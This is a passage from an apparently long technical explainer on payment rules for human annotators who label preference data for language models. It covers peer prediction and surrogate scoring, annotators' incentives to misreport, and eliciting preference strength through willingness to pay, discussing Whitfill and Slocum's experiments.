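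The determinant handles opposite tastes better. Two annotators who always disagree produce a large negative determinant in each group, and the product of the two is positive, so they earn as much as two who always agree. But they must disagree consistently. Suppose they always agree about code and always disagree about poems, and judge equal numbers of each. Their answers look unrelated overall, so they earn nothing on average if they answer honestly. One of them can get them both paid by reversing every answer about poems, which makes the two agree perfectly but adds false preferences to the dataset.

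Another remedy is to compare annotators only with peers who have similar tastes, much as the Last.fm payment used friends. *The Square Root Agreement Rule for Incentivizing Truthful Feedback on Online Platforms* (2015) describes an extension of correlated agreement that groups annotators in a mixed population. If annotators who like brief responses were scored only against each other, honesty would be profitable for them again. The requester would have to form the groups from answers given under flat pay, since annotators who knew their answers determined their group could choose a convenient one. Even then, similar answers don't prove similar tastes. Annotators who always pick the longer response would form a very consistent group and be paid for staying in it.

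## Scoring a confidence report against another annotator

Most of the rules so far ask annotators for a choice or a grade. A requester who wants to know how sure annotators are could instead ask for a probability, and score it against another annotator's choice when there is no expert answer.

### What a peer's choice rewards

The best report is now a forecast of the peer's choice, which may not be the better response. Suppose an annotator is 90% sure that A is better and the peer picks the better response 75% of the time. The chance that the peer chose A is

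0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.70

so a report of 70% pays best. In general, an annotator with confidence p facing this peer should report 0.25 + 0.5p. Even someone who is certain should never go above 75%.

Scoring a confidence report against another annotator's choice works if the question is "How likely is it that another annotator chose A?" The answer is then a forecast of the share of annotators who choose A. If the question is how likely A is to be better, the rule pays annotators to understate their confidence.

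The requester could try to undo this by subtracting 0.25 from each report and doubling the result. But the report also depends on how accurate the annotator thinks the peer is. An annotator who is 90% sure, and thinks the peer is right 90% of the time, would report 0.82, which the requester would convert to a confidence of 114%.

Scoring against a peer also weakens the incentive to work. On gold questions, the prize in a quadratic bonus had to be $2.22 to cover 20 cents of effort. The same effort moves an annotator's forecast of this peer's choice only from 50% to 65%, so the prize has to be $8.89.

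### Correcting for the peer's mistakes

Surrogate scoring rules, from Liu, Wang and Chen, in *Surrogate Scoring Rules*, build the peer's error rates into the payment. Let S(q, A) be what an ordinary proper scoring rule would pay for a report of q if A were known to be better, and S(q, B) what it would pay if B were. Let e_A be the chance that the peer wrongly chooses B when A is better, and e_B the chance that the peer wrongly chooses A when B is better. If the peer chose A, the annotator earns

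[(1 − e_B) × S(q, A) − e_A × S(q, B)] / (1 − e_A − e_B)

and if the peer chose B, the annotator earns

[(1 − e_A) × S(q, B) − e_B × S(q, A)] / (1 − e_A − e_B)

These weights make the peer's mistakes cancel out on average. When A is better, the average payment is S(q, A), and when B is better, it is S(q, B). With both error rates at 25%, the first formula becomes 1.5 × S(q, A) − 0.5 × S(q, B). The table applies the quadratic rule to the annotator who is 90% sure, with payments as shares of the prize.

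| Payment | Report | If the peer chose A | If the peer chose B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 0.7 | 0.91 | 0.51 | 0.79 |
| Uncorrected | 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.19 | 0.75 |
| Surrogate | 0.7 | 1.11 | 0.31 | 0.87 |
| Surrogate | 0.9 | 1.39 | −0.21 | 0.91 |

The honest report now earns the highest average score, 0.91, which is what the annotator would expect if an infallible expert decided the payment. The annotator no longer has to guess how accurate colleagues are, because the requester supplies that figure. A prize of $2.22 is again enough to make the effort worthwhile.

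However, the correction makes pay more erratic. It doubles the gap between the two possible payments when peers are right 75% of the time, and multiplies it by five when they are right 60% of the time. It can also leave annotators owing money. Adding half the prize to every payment prevents this when peers are right 75% of the time.

### Estimating the error rates

Without expert answers, the requester has to work out the error rates from the annotators' reports. An earlier version of the work, *Surrogate Scoring Rules and a Uniform Dominant Truth Serum* (Liu and Chen, 2018), does this by counting agreements. At least three annotators judge each comparison, and the requester counts how often a single annotator chooses A, how often a pair both choose it, and how often all three do.

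Suppose A always comes from a newer model, which gives the better response 60% of the time, and annotators are right 75% of the time. One annotator then chooses A on 55% of comparisons, two both choose it on 36%, and three all choose it on 26%. If annotators instead chose A at random 55% of the time, these figures would be 55%, 30% and 17%. The only other explanation that fits the original figures is that A is better 40% of the time and annotators are wrong 75% of the time. A requester who knows which model is usually better can rule this out.

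Liu and Chen prove that some such hint is necessary, because without one, honest answers look exactly like answers that everyone has reversed. The method also fails if A and B are each better exactly half the time, as they would be if the requester assigned the letters at random. The requester can still shuffle the responses on the screen but should count the answers by model. Alternatively, Liu and Chen suggest adding questions with known answers until the two sides are unbalanced.

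They tested the estimates on seven sets of yes-or-no judgements with known answers. The table shows four of these sets. The last column gives the result of the surrogate formula for someone who is 90% sure the answer is yes and knows their peers' true error rates.

| Questions | True error rates when the answer is yes / no | Estimated error rates | Best-paid report |
|---|---|---|---|
| State capitals | 0.45 / 0.22 | 0.45 / 0.22 | 90% |
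| Art prices | 0.13 / 0.61 | 0.13 / 0.57 | 91% |
| Skin lesions | 0.29 / 0.43 | 0.13 / 0.29 | 68% |
| General knowledge | 0.49 / 0.45 | 0.35 / 0.31 | 57% |

The estimates for art prices are good even though people were usually wrong when the answer was no. Liu and Chen also consider the general-knowledge estimates reasonable, but that seems too favorable, because people's answers to those questions were barely better than chance and the method greatly overestimated their accuracy. An annotator who doesn't know about such an error can still exploit it by learning from experience that cautious reports pay better.

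The scores were more reliable than the error rates. In Liu and Chen's data, people's average surrogate scores came close to the quadratic scores they would have earned against the right answers. In tests on 14 sets of human forecasts, Liu and colleagues found that surrogate scores reflected people's true accuracy better than other peer-based scores did. *Replication Markets*, a project on whether scientific findings can be reproduced, used surrogate scores in a survey to weight each person's prediction (*Replication Markets*, 2020). A developer could weight annotators in the same way. The tests on existing forecasts show that the scores can identify accurate people, but not that paying by the scores makes anyone more accurate.

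### When a comparison misleads everyone

Under a surrogate rule, honest reporting is an annotator's best strategy whatever the other annotators do, provided that there are enough comparisons and annotators, the error rates are correct, the others' answers carry some information, and each person treats all comparisons the same way. If everybody always answers A, the estimated error rates add up to one and the rule pays nothing.

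Liu and Chen show that the same guarantee is impossible if annotators can treat each comparison differently. Two annotators could form opposite views while facing identical reports from everyone else. For honesty to be strictly best for both, answering A would have to pay one of them more than answering B, and pay the other less. But the payment depends only on the reports, so each answer must pay both annotators the same amount.

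A more practical difficulty is that some comparisons are harder than others. The surrogate formula assumes that, once we know which response is better, an annotator's impression reveals nothing more about what the peer chose. It also uses one pair of error rates for all comparisons. Suppose B is long and fluent but contains a subtle mistake, and the annotator who is 90% sure of A has noticed it. This annotator expects a peer to choose A only 40% of the time if A is better, and 10% of the time if B is. The chance that the peer chose A is 0.37. If the requester still assumes error rates of 25%, the best-paid report is

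(0.37 − 0.25) / 0.5 = 0.24

An annotator who is 90% sure of A does best by claiming to be 76% sure of B. Careful annotators are most valuable on comparisons like this. The requester can reduce the problem by estimating error rates separately for categories such as code, poems and medical questions, but those rates won't identify a single misleading comparison within a category. Only an expert's answer would reliably protect the annotator who found the mistake.

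### Scoring two probabilities or two numbers together

Surrogate rules reduce the peer's report to a choice between A and B, which discards the peer's confidence. Kong and Schoenebeck designed a rule that scores probability reports across many comparisons. According to Liu and colleagues, honest reporting is an equilibrium under this rule, but it may not be an annotator's best strategy if others are dishonest.

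Schoenebeck and Yu give a more general recipe in *Learning and Strongly Truthful Multi-Task Peer Prediction*. It starts from a ratio, which is how often two reports occur together on the same comparison, divided by how often they would by chance. Suppose A and B are each better half the time and annotators' impressions are related only through which one is better. For two honest confidence reports q and r, the ratio is then

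2 × [qr + (1 − q)(1 − r)]

Reports of 0.9 and 0.8 give a ratio of 1.48, so they occur together about one and a half times as often as they would by chance. Reports of 0.9 and 0.2 give 0.52. One version of the payment is 1 plus the natural logarithm of the ratio on a shared comparison, minus the ratio for two reports on different comparisons. As in the bonus-penalty rule, the subtraction removes what annotators could earn without looking at the comparisons.

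Suppose the peer is calibrated and always reports 0.8 or 0.2. An annotator who is 90% sure then expects to earn 0.12 units by reporting 0.9, 0.09 by reporting 0.7, and 0.11 by claiming certainty. Neither annotator has to report anything about the other.

The same method works for numbers on a continuous scale, so it could be used for preference strength. A simpler version of the payment counts two reports as a match when the ratio for the pair is above 1, then applies a bonus and a penalty, much like correlated agreement. Suppose reported strengths follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and two annotators' reports on the same comparison have a correlation of 0.5. A report of 0 then matches any report within 0.93 of zero, while a report of 2 matches almost any report above 0.41. Every report has a different set of matches, so an annotator who expects peers to be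 honest does best by reporting their own number.

The requester has to know the ratios or learn them from the reports. Schoenebeck and Yu use a machine-learning model to learn them. In their design, a badly learned model can only lower average pay, and a dishonest strategy can't earn more on average than honesty would with a perfect model.

The determinant rule described earlier works poorly for confidence reports. Schoenebeck and Yu give an example in which a paper is either good or bad and reviewers mark it "reject", "neutral" or "accept". The marks are informative, but the determinant of their joint probabilities is zero, so honest reviewers earn nothing on average. Honest annotators also earn nothing on average on any confidence scale with three or more steps if their reports are related only through which of two responses is better.

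Aznag, Bowers and colleagues (2026), in *Sample Complexity of Peer Prediction*, offer an alternative for scales with a fixed number of steps. They show that every proper scoring rule has a matching peer payment, based on how much one person's report improves a forecast of the other's. The quadratic version needs fewer than three shared comparisons on average, though it can sometimes need many more. It also penalizes any blurring of the grades that loses information about the peer's report, which the determinant does not do in the reviewing example.

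### Squeezing an impression into a few grades

The guarantees for choices and grades usually assume that an annotator's private signal is one of the answers on the form, but real impressions are much richer. An annotator may think A is better by an amount between "slightly" and "much", and must round it. Chen and colleagues list feedback for language models among the settings where people have to compress what they know in this way. Their payment for rankings still works in this case, but only because annotators report nothing except the order.

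*Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports* (Frongillo, Kash and Monroe, 2025) examines what happens to the other rules. In its main example, each item has a true value drawn from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and each person perceives it with an independent error of the same size. In a comparison, the value would be how much better A is than B. The requester asks, "Is A much better?" and instructs annotators to answer yes when the difference is above some threshold.

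Plain agreement pay with the line at 0.1 fails, even though it works by the usual analysis. That analysis considers only whether an annotator is above the line, and if one is, there is a 64% chance that a peer is too. But an annotator whose impression is 0.11 knows more than that and puts the chance at only 48%, so "no" pays better. Once annotators near the line switch to "no", the effective line moves up and the people just above it have the same reason to switch, until everyone says "no" to everything.

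The bonus-penalty rule prevents this collapse but still moves the line between no and yes. Suppose the guidelines put the line at 1, so that 24% of honest answers are yes. An annotator with an impression of 0.5 should say no. But they think there is a 27% chance that a peer says yes to this comparison, compared with 24% for a different one, so saying yes earns more on average. The same is true for anyone with an impression above 0.27. As these annotators switch to yes, the line moves down until it reaches zero and half of all answers are yes. Frongillo and colleagues find that the line also ends up there under the robust truth serum and the determinant rule. In this model, the payments lead annotators to treat "much better" as "better than the median", however the requester defines it in the guidelines.

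Longer scales have the same problem. With four grades and the bonus-penalty rule, all four survive only if individual errors are at most half the size of the real differences between items. Otherwise some grades fall out of use. Counting neighboring grades as a match keeps all four in use even when errors are as large as the real differences, but the lines settle at about −0.73, 0 and 0.73. Each of the two "much better" grades then covers about 30% of comparisons, whatever the guidelines say. (On a three-point scale this fix fails, because the middle grade matches everything and earns nothing.)

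Frongillo and colleagues suggest asking for more grades than the requester needs and merging them afterwards. With four grades, a requester who wants a yes-or-no label can choose among three dividing lines instead of accepting the median, but still can't put a line anywhere they like. If the items fall into three or more distinct clusters, more lines become stable, though the requester may not know whether the items are clustered this way.

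These results come from a mathematical model. The drift depends on annotators noticing small differences in average pay, and few people seemed to notice such differences under Healy's linear rule.

Confidence buttons avoid the problem if the requester scores them with the quadratic rule. If the buttons are labeled 50%, 70% and 90%, the one nearest the annotator's belief pays the most on average, so the requester's choice of labels sets the cutoffs between buttons. A surrogate rule keeps this property as long as its error rates are right. This is a good reason to label the steps of a scale with probabilities of a stated event instead of words such as "slightly" and "much".

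### A week of paid forecasting

*The Effectiveness of Peer Prediction in Long-Term Forecasting* (Mandal, Radanović and Parkes, 2020) reports one of the few experiments that paid people for probability estimates based on how they compared with other people's estimates. For seven days in October 2018, 891 Mechanical Turk workers forecast 18 events in sports, politics, the economy and entertainment, such as whether Bitcoin's price would pass $6,500 that Saturday. They could change their forecasts at any time.

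One group earned a quadratic score once the outcomes were known, and got a daily reminder to update their forecasts. A second earned a daily bonus from correlated agreement, which sorted forecasts into ten bins and compared each one with those of 100 other people. A third earned the quadratic score but also saw each day which quarter of the group their peer score fell in. The fourth earned half its expected bonus from the quadratic score and half from correlated agreement. The expected bonus in all four groups was 4 cents per question per day. Participants never saw the formulas, but they could try out forecasts and see how the bonus changed.

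The two groups with daily peer payments updated their forecasts more often, returned on more days and made larger changes than the group with only the quadratic score. The group that saw its rank returned less often than the group with only the quadratic score. Rank feedback was associated with more and larger updates only among the 75 most active people in each group.

More activity didn't make individuals more accurate. The table shows average scores, where 1 is perfect. The last column is for a combined forecast from the 75 most active people, with more weight given to those who updated more and the result pushed away from 50%.

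| Group | Individual final forecasts | Simple average of the group | Weighted combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic score | 0.725 | 0.804 | 0.872 |
| Peer payment | 0.720 | 0.799 | 0.834 |
| Quadratic score and peer rank | 0.726 | 0.805 | 0.891 |
| Half of each payment | 0.717 | 0.790 | 0.851 |

The four groups' average individual scores did not differ statistically significantly, and all were below the 0.75 that anyone could get by always answering 50%. Combining forecasts improved scores a lot, and the quadratic and rank groups had the best combined scores. Over all 18 questions, the differences between groups under the weighted combination were not significant. But on easy questions and on questions where news kept arriving, these two groups did significantly better than the others under some ways of combining forecasts.

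Mandal and colleagues recommend the rank feedback and expect it to do better in longer projects. The evidence for this is weak, since the rank feedback discouraged people from returning and its lead in accuracy was small. They suspect that daily peer payments hurt accuracy on easy questions by encouraging needless updates. The higher activity in the groups paid daily peer bonuses may also have little to do with peer prediction, because only those groups got any money during the week. Another kind of daily payment might have brought people back just as often.

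The experiment suggests that payment rules for annotation should not be judged by how active annotators are. A vendor could easily see more clicks and revised answers after introducing peer bonuses, but would need gold questions to find out whether the labels had improved.

### Whether these rules reach preference strength

Scoring a report against a peer's choice with a quadratic rule directly elicits the annotator's estimate of what share of the population prefers each response. Annotators don't need to have the same tastes, since someone who likes brief responses can still forecast that most people will choose the detailed one. Surrogate rules can elicit confidence that a response is better, but only where one response really is better and annotators' mistakes are mostly independent. For two poems with no agreed expert, the surrogate calculation still produces error rates, even though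 there is no correct choice to measure errors against.

Neither rule measures preference strength, because an honest annotator would report 98% confidence for both the spelling correction and the far more important medical correction.

Schoenebeck and Yu's payment for continuous reports comes closer, because annotators can report 1 for the spelling correction, 15 for the better poem and 200 for the medical correction. If everyone else reports honestly and the requester has already fixed the scoring function, an annotator who reports different numbers loses money. But suppose all the annotators report the square roots of their preference strengths, which are 1, 3.9 and 14. Each square root corresponds to exactly one preference strength, so no information is lost and the reports predict each other just as well as before. A requester who learns the scoring function from these reports will pay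 the same as for honest ones. Schoenebeck and Yu's theorem allows for this, since it guarantees that honesty pays strictly more only than strategies that lose information.

The medical correction is now worth 14 spelling corrections instead of 200, and neither the payments nor the statistics would reveal the change. The rule can reward annotators for keeping to a shared scale, but it can't show that equal steps on the scale are equally important.

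## Measuring preference strength by willingness to pay

Annotators' reports alone can't establish how many "slightly better" improvements are worth one "much better" improvement, so a requester has to tie the steps on the scale to something outside the reports. Economists usually choose money. Five dollars buys five times as much as one dollar, so someone who values one improvement at $5 should be willing to give up four improvements worth $1 each to get it.

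Whitfill and Slocum asked annotators for their willingness to pay, which is the most an annotator would spend to replace the worse response with the better one.

### Making the stated price honest

People have little reason to think hard about a price they won't have to pay, and if they expect to pay whatever price they name, they have a reason to understate it. The Becker–DeGroot–Marschak (BDM) procedure deals with both problems. An earlier example used it to elicit a probability, but its inventors published it in 1964 as a way to measure how much something is worth to a person.

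Suppose a user has a rough translation of a letter, and a polished one would be worth $3 to her. She states a bid, knowing that the organizer will then draw a random price between $0 and $10. If the price is no higher than her bid, she pays that price and gets the polished translation. Otherwise, she pays nothing and keeps the rough one. The table shows her gain or loss under three bids.

| Price drawn | Bid of $2 | Bid of $3 | Bid of $5 |
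|---|---|---|---|
| $1.50 | +$1.50 | +$1.50 | +$1.50 |
| $2.50 | 0 | +$0.50 | +$0.50 |
| $4.00 | 0 | 0 | −$1.00 |
| $6.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Her bid determines only whether she buys, because the random draw sets the price. Bidding below $3 makes her miss some good purchases, and bidding above $3 commits her to some bad ones. Averaged over all prices from zero to $10, the three bids earn her 40, 45 and 25 cents. The average loss from a false bid is the squared error divided by twice the price range, so a bid that is $1 off costs her only 5 cents. The Vickrey auction, which Schmidt and Bijmolt (2020) describe in *Accurately measuring willingness to pay for consumer goods*, uses the same principle, since the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid.

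Many people misunderstand the BDM procedure. In *Misconceptions and Game Form Recognition of the BDM Method*, Cason and Plott gave participants a card they could exchange for $2 and asked for the lowest price at which they would sell it. The honest answer was $2, but 83% of participants named a price more than five cents away from it. Bull, Courty and colleagues (2019) broadly replicated the result in *Failure of the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak mechanism in inexperienced subjects*. One explanation is that people think they will trade at the price they name. If the user with the translation believed this, her best bid would be $1.50, half of what the translation is worth to her.

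Horlick, Palma and Drichoutis (2025) note in *BDM Variance Pre-Analysis Plan* that the range of possible prices also affects bids, although in theory it shouldn't. A requester who draws prices up to $10 will probably measure different preference strengths from one who draws prices up to $100.

### Why choices alone are not enough

Whitfill and Slocum base their case for asking about money on their theorem that no method trained only on choices can select the developer's most preferred model for every set of feasible models and every possible preference. They need only two prompts to prove it.

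Suppose two developers can each train either of two models, which differ only in how they answer a medical question and a request to edit a cover letter. The developers agree that Model 1 gives the better medical answer and Model 2 the better letter, but one cares more about the medical answer and the other cares more about the letter. Annotators who faithfully represent either developer would make the same choices between responses. A method that uses only those choices must therefore select the same model for both developers, which is the wrong model for one of them. Collecting more choices doesn't help, because the two datasets remain identical.

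The theorem doesn't show how often training on choices picks the wrong model. It also assumes that repeating a comparison always produces the same choice. *ResponseRank* points out that if choices vary, their frequencies contain some information about strength. But the spelling and medical corrections show how misleading that information can be.

Whitfill and Slocum also checked whether training sacrifices some prompts for others. They used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model, and tracked the error on 100 comparisons kept out of the training data. The average error fell, but 27% of the comparisons ended with a higher error than they began with. So training does make trade-offs, and the choices don't show which ones the developer would accept.

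### Fitting rewards to sums of money

With a sum of money w for each comparison, Whitfill and Slocum choose the rewards that minimize the total of

(r(better response) − r(worse response) − w)²

They then train the language model to maximize average reward. They prove that this always selects the most preferred feasible model if the data cover every prompt and every pair of responses and the sums accurately measure the value of each improvement. They also derive a version that, like DPO, needs no separate reward model.

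Minimizing squared error makes the fitted gap the average of the annotators' answers. If three annotators value the same improvement at $2, $3 and $40, the fitted gap is $15. One careless or extravagant answer can therefore change the gap a lot, whereas a careless choice between two responses counts as only one vote.

### Five annotators and 25,000 sums

Whitfill and Slocum had five annotators name sums of money for over 25,000 comparisons. Some of the annotators were undergraduates and others were experienced Upwork freelancers. The prompts and responses came from Anthropic's dataset of conversations about helpfulness and harmlessness and from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots. The annotators said that naming a sum took only about 6–10% longer than just choosing a response.

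None of the annotators paid the sums they named. They earned about $15 an hour, plus bonuses for "accuracy as measured by congruence", which apparently means agreement with the other annotators. Annotators who wanted the bonus had a reason to name a typical sum. In some of the work, annotators treated a reference improvement as worth 1 and valued other improvements relative to it, instead of in money. The final dataset includes both kinds of answer.

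On a small separate set that several annotators judged, congruence was about 67%. If congruence is how often two annotators chose the same response, guessing would give 50%, so the agreement is modest. Each comparison in the training data had only one annotator, so no other answer could offset an unusual one. An annotator with no real preference can also name a precise-looking amount. One test that Ghafouri and colleagues recommend is whether annotators name similar sums when they see the same comparison again, but Whitfill and Slocum don't report this.

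Whitfill and Slocum divide each person's sums by their standard deviation. They justify this with a theorem that multiplying all rewards by the same positive number leaves a developer's preferences unchanged, but the theorem doesn't cover dividing different annotators' sums by different numbers. Doing so is safe if the annotators were expressing the same priorities in different units, but it removes a real disagreement if one of them thought the differences in quality were smaller.

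Two checks suggest that the sums contain information. In a randomly chosen high-value example, one response explained common data structures and the other consisted only of "#NAME?", a spreadsheet error message. In a low-value example, both responses defined the nuclear family accurately. Whitfill and Slocum also found that a model trained on the sums predicted new sums with 56% less squared error than one trained on choices. The sums therefore follow a pattern a model can learn, though they may still be on the wrong scale.

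A third check is less convincing. The sums cluster more tightly around the middle than they would in a logistic distribution, and Whitfill and Slocum take this as evidence against the Bradley–Terry model. But that model describes how judgments of a single pair vary, and it implies nothing about the spread of strengths across thousands of different pairs.

### Three training experiments

The first experiment most directly tests whether sums help select the right model. Annotators compared two models that differed on only three prompts. For each prompt, they chose a response and named a sum, then said which model they preferred overall. Whitfill and Slocum used the prompt-level answers to find the best mixture of the two models, and counted a method as correct if its mixture gave more weight to the model the annotator preferred.

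When there is only one number to adjust, DPO favors the model that wins on more prompts, while the method trained on dollar amounts favors the model whose wins are worth more in total. For example, if Model 1 has one win worth $6 and Model 2 has two wins worth $1 and $2, DPO favors Model 2 and the other method favors Model 1.

In 401 cases, the sums selected the preferred model 90.3% of the time and DPO 83.3%. In the 48 cases where the methods disagreed, the sums were right 91.7% of the time and DPO 33.3%. These percentages add up to more than 100 because annotators accepted either model in 12 of those cases. In the other 36, the sums were right 32 times.

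This is good evidence that the dollar amounts carry information about importance that choices lack. But the same person supplied both the amounts and the overall verdict, and someone who had just written down $6, $1 and $2 could easily add them up to reach the verdict. The standard errors are calculated as if all 401 cases were independent, although they came from a small group of annotators. Whitfill and Slocum also piloted several designs and expanded the one with promising results, which may have made the advantage look larger than it is.

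The second experiment used no human judgments. A reward model supplied the true value of each response, and Whitfill and Slocum trained Mistral-7B, a small language model, on either the exact differences in value or just their signs. Training on the differences produced responses with a 50% higher average reward. It also achieved more in 2,000 training steps than DPO did in over 14,000. This shows how much perfect measurements of strength could help, but dollar amounts guessed by five people are imperfect.

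In the third experiment, Whitfill and Slocum trained the same small model on the human data. The table compares the two methods. "Agreement" is how often the trained model favored the response the annotator preferred. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet judged importance and whether each difference was in substance or style.

| Measure | Trained on choices | Trained on sums |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 51.1% | 51.6% |
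| Agreement, weighted by the stated sums | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Agreement, weighted by importance | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Agreement on differences of substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Agreement on differences of style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Win rate against GPT-4 on the Arena-Hard benchmark | 3.8% | 5.9% |

Using the sums made the model give more weight to substance and less to style, as Whitfill and Slocum intended. The gain in the importance-weighted row is small, but it is useful evidence because the weights didn't come from the annotators. However, both models' predictions matched the annotators' choices only slightly more often than chance, so neither model had learned much about which response people prefer.

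The Arena-Hard result is about 55% more wins, but both rates are very low and Whitfill and Slocum give no margin of error. If each rate came from 500 prompts, the gap would be about ten wins, or 1.5 standard errors. The results also depend heavily on how far training lets the model move from its starting point. Agreement was 50% for choices and 65% for sums at one setting, but 34% for both at another, which is worse than guessing. The sums did better on both weighted measures at all three settings, so the direction of the effect is more believable than its size.

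### What people state and what they pay

Whitfill and Slocum call real payments ideal but difficult to arrange for language models. They defend using answers that involve no real payment by citing *A Meta-Analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation* (Murphy, Allen and colleagues), which compares what people said they would pay for various goods with what they or similar people did pay. Schmidt and Bijmolt made the same comparison for private goods and services, and *Factors Explaining Hypothetical Bias* (Atozou, Tamini and colleagues, 2020) made it for both public and private goods. In the table, a ratio of 2 means that stated payments were twice the real ones.

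| Review | Studies | Median ratio | Average ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Murphy and colleagues | 28 | 1.35 | 2.60 |
| Schmidt and Bijmolt | 77 | not given | 1.21 |
| Atozou and colleagues | 87 | 1.41 | 2.11 |

People usually overstate by a moderate amount, but a few very large overstatements raise the simple averages. Schmidt and Bijmolt's average is lower partly because they averaged the logarithms of the ratios, which reduces the effect of extreme cases. In one case of large overstatement, Dillon and Tomaselli (2025), in *Licensed to Deal*, auctioned business licenses in a low-income country and found that real stakes reduced bids to about a fifth of their hypothetical level.

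Dividing by the standard deviation would remove a constant overstatement, such as annotators always naming twice the true value. But Murphy and colleagues found that the bias grows with the amount. In their model, a stated $10 corresponds to about $10 in real payments, while a stated $32.50 corresponds to only about $16. The larger sum is therefore worth about 1.6 times as much as the smaller one, not the stated 3.25 times, and no single scaling factor can correct that. The model is based on different goods in different studies, so the pattern may not hold among one person's answers. Still, their paper only partly supports Whitfill and Slocum's use of unpaid sums.

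The bias also depends on what people are valuing. Schmidt and Bijmolt estimate that answers to direct questions overstate real payments by 9% for everyday goods but by 28% for specialty goods, which buyers find harder to assess. If the same pattern holds for responses, annotators may overstate the value of improvements they don't fully understand.

Better instructions can probably reduce the problem. Researchers have tried telling people beforehand that respondents tend to overstate, asking afterward how certain they are, and stressing that their answers will have consequences. Atozou and colleagues report a median ratio of 1.08 with such corrections and 1.58 without them. They also report that *Understanding hypothetical bias* (2018), which covers 131 studies, found less bias with these three techniques. A requester can adopt them at almost no cost.

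### Who would pay for a better response

The BDM procedure works because the bidder gets the item. An annotator judges a response to somebody else's prompt and has no use for it afterward. If a vendor asked annotators to bid their own money for the better response, the honest bid would usually be zero, however important the improvement. The procedure would correctly measure what the response is worth to the annotator, which isn't what the developer wants to know.

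Users do benefit from getting a better response to their own prompt. A developer could give each user $10, show them two responses to that prompt, and let them bid for the right to use the better one. To avoid selling every response, the developer could collect bids on 50 pairs and randomly draw one to count, a method that Schmidt and Bijmolt describe for choices among products. The stakes are then real, but drawing one pair in 50 makes them even smaller. With prices up to $10, the expected cost of bidding $1 too high or too low falls from 5 cents to a tenth of a cent.

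Text is also hard to sell after the buyer has read it. A developer could show only a preview of a long report or program, but then the bid would measure the appeal of the preview. Even a perfect sale would measure only what the user thinks the response is worth to them. Someone who can't recognize a dangerous dose won't pay to avoid it, and someone who wants help with a fraud will pay more for the response that provides it.

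Whitfill and Slocum suggest studying fixed budgets and choices between lotteries. An annotator with a fixed budget might have 100 points to divide among ten corrections, so giving more to one leaves less for the others. The points measure the relative importance of corrections within a batch. They can't be compared across batches unless every batch includes a common reference item, because ten spelling corrections get the same 100 points as ten medical ones.

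The best way for an annotator to allocate points also depends on how points affect the outcome. Suppose an annotator has 100 points and values two corrections at 1 and 3, and each point raises the chance that the developer makes a correction by the same amount. The annotator should put all 100 points on the more valuable correction, just as a linear scoring rule rewards claims of certainty. The developer can prevent this by requiring n² points for n units of influence. The best plan is then to put 10 points on the first correction and 90 on the second, which gives them about 3.2 and 9.5 units of influence and preserves the ratio of 1 to 3.

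In a lottery choice, an annotator might compare a guaranteed improvement to a poem with a 10% chance of correcting a medical answer. If the two seem equally good, the medical correction is worth ten times as much. Whitfill and Slocum's theory favors this method. In their model, a developer's preferences among models that randomize their answers with different probabilities determine the ratios between preference strengths, without reference to money. However, the Pittsburgh experiments showed that people often choose badly between lotteries, and comparing a medical correction with a spelling correction might require a 0.5% chance of the medical correction. A requester could avoid such small chances by comparing the two in steps, using improvements of intermediate value.

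Points and lotteries have real consequences only if the developer acts on the result, for instance by training on the correction that wins. The annotator must also care about the outcome, because one who doesn't can divide the points at random and lose nothing.

Paying annotators a bonus for predicting someone else's price seems more practical. Whitfill and Slocum treat the developer's own preference as the target, so senior staff could price the improvements in a few hundred gold comparisons. If the bonus fell with the squared difference between the annotator's price and the staff's, annotators would do best to report the average of the prices they think the staff might have set. This would measure how well annotators understand the developer's priorities. The staff's prices would still be hypothetical, so the original difficulty would remain for them.

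A requester could also ask an easier question, such as "Would this improvement be worth more than $5?" *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (2026) notes that people find exact values hard to report and often find it easier to say whether a preference is strong or weak. It represents this answer as whether the difference in value exceeds a threshold. The $5 figure gives that threshold a stated meaning, which a label like "much better" lacks.

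### When a dollar isn't worth the same to everyone

Whitfill and Slocum assume that value is linear in money, meaning that losing a dollar matters equally to a person however much they have already spent. This is reasonable for small sums but fails for large ones, because nobody can pay more than they have or can borrow. The failure matters because the most important corrections should attract the largest sums.

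Suppose a person has $1,000 and values money by its logarithm, so that losing half of it hurts equally at any level of wealth. If they would pay $10 for a small improvement, they would pay about $865 for one that matters 200 times as much, which is only 87 times the price. Someone with $10,000 and the same preferences would pay about $100 and $8,650. Dividing each person's payments by the standard deviation of those payments removes the difference between the two people, but the larger improvement still counts for less than half of what it should relative to the smaller one.

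Hypothetical questions avoid the spending limit but leave annotators to imagine one. Some may think of their own bank balance, others of a typical user's or the developer's. Specifying a budget and a user in the instructions could settle this, for example a patient with $500 to spend on medical advice.

If a developer trained on real payments from users, wealth would also influence whose preferences count. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) defines a standard training goal as maximizing expected reward across annotators, which would be easy to calculate if their preference strengths were known. Dollars are not a fair substitute for those strengths, because a rich user may pay $50 for a change in tone while a poor user can pay only $5 for a correction that matters far more to them. Rescaling each user's payments would reduce the advantage of wealth, but it would also give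 a user who barely cares which response they get as much influence as one who depends on the answer.

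## Turning noisy scores into pay

The payment rules so far are designed to pay the most, on average, for careful, honest work. But a vendor pays an annotator for one batch of comparisons, and within a batch luck can affect the score more than care does. In the example with the newer and older models, the bonus-penalty rule gives a careful annotator an average of 0.08 points per comparison and a coin-flipper an average of zero. Over fifty comparisons scored against one honest peer, the careful annotator's average has a standard deviation of about 0.09. It falls below zero in roughly one batch in five, and the coin-flipper outscores the careful annotator more than a quarter of the time.

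### Expert checks and repeated comparisons

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, model an annotator who attends to a fraction η of the comparisons and flips a coin on the rest. The vendor can't see η but can estimate it by having an expert judge some of the same comparisons. The chance that the annotator and the expert agree is

(1 + cη) / 2

where c is larger the more often they would agree if the annotator attended to everything. Suppose a fully attentive annotator matches the expert 80% of the time, so c is 0.6. Someone who attends to only 80% of the comparisons still matches the expert 74% of the time. To tell these two annotators apart with a 10% chance of error in each direction, the vendor needs about 320 expert checks.

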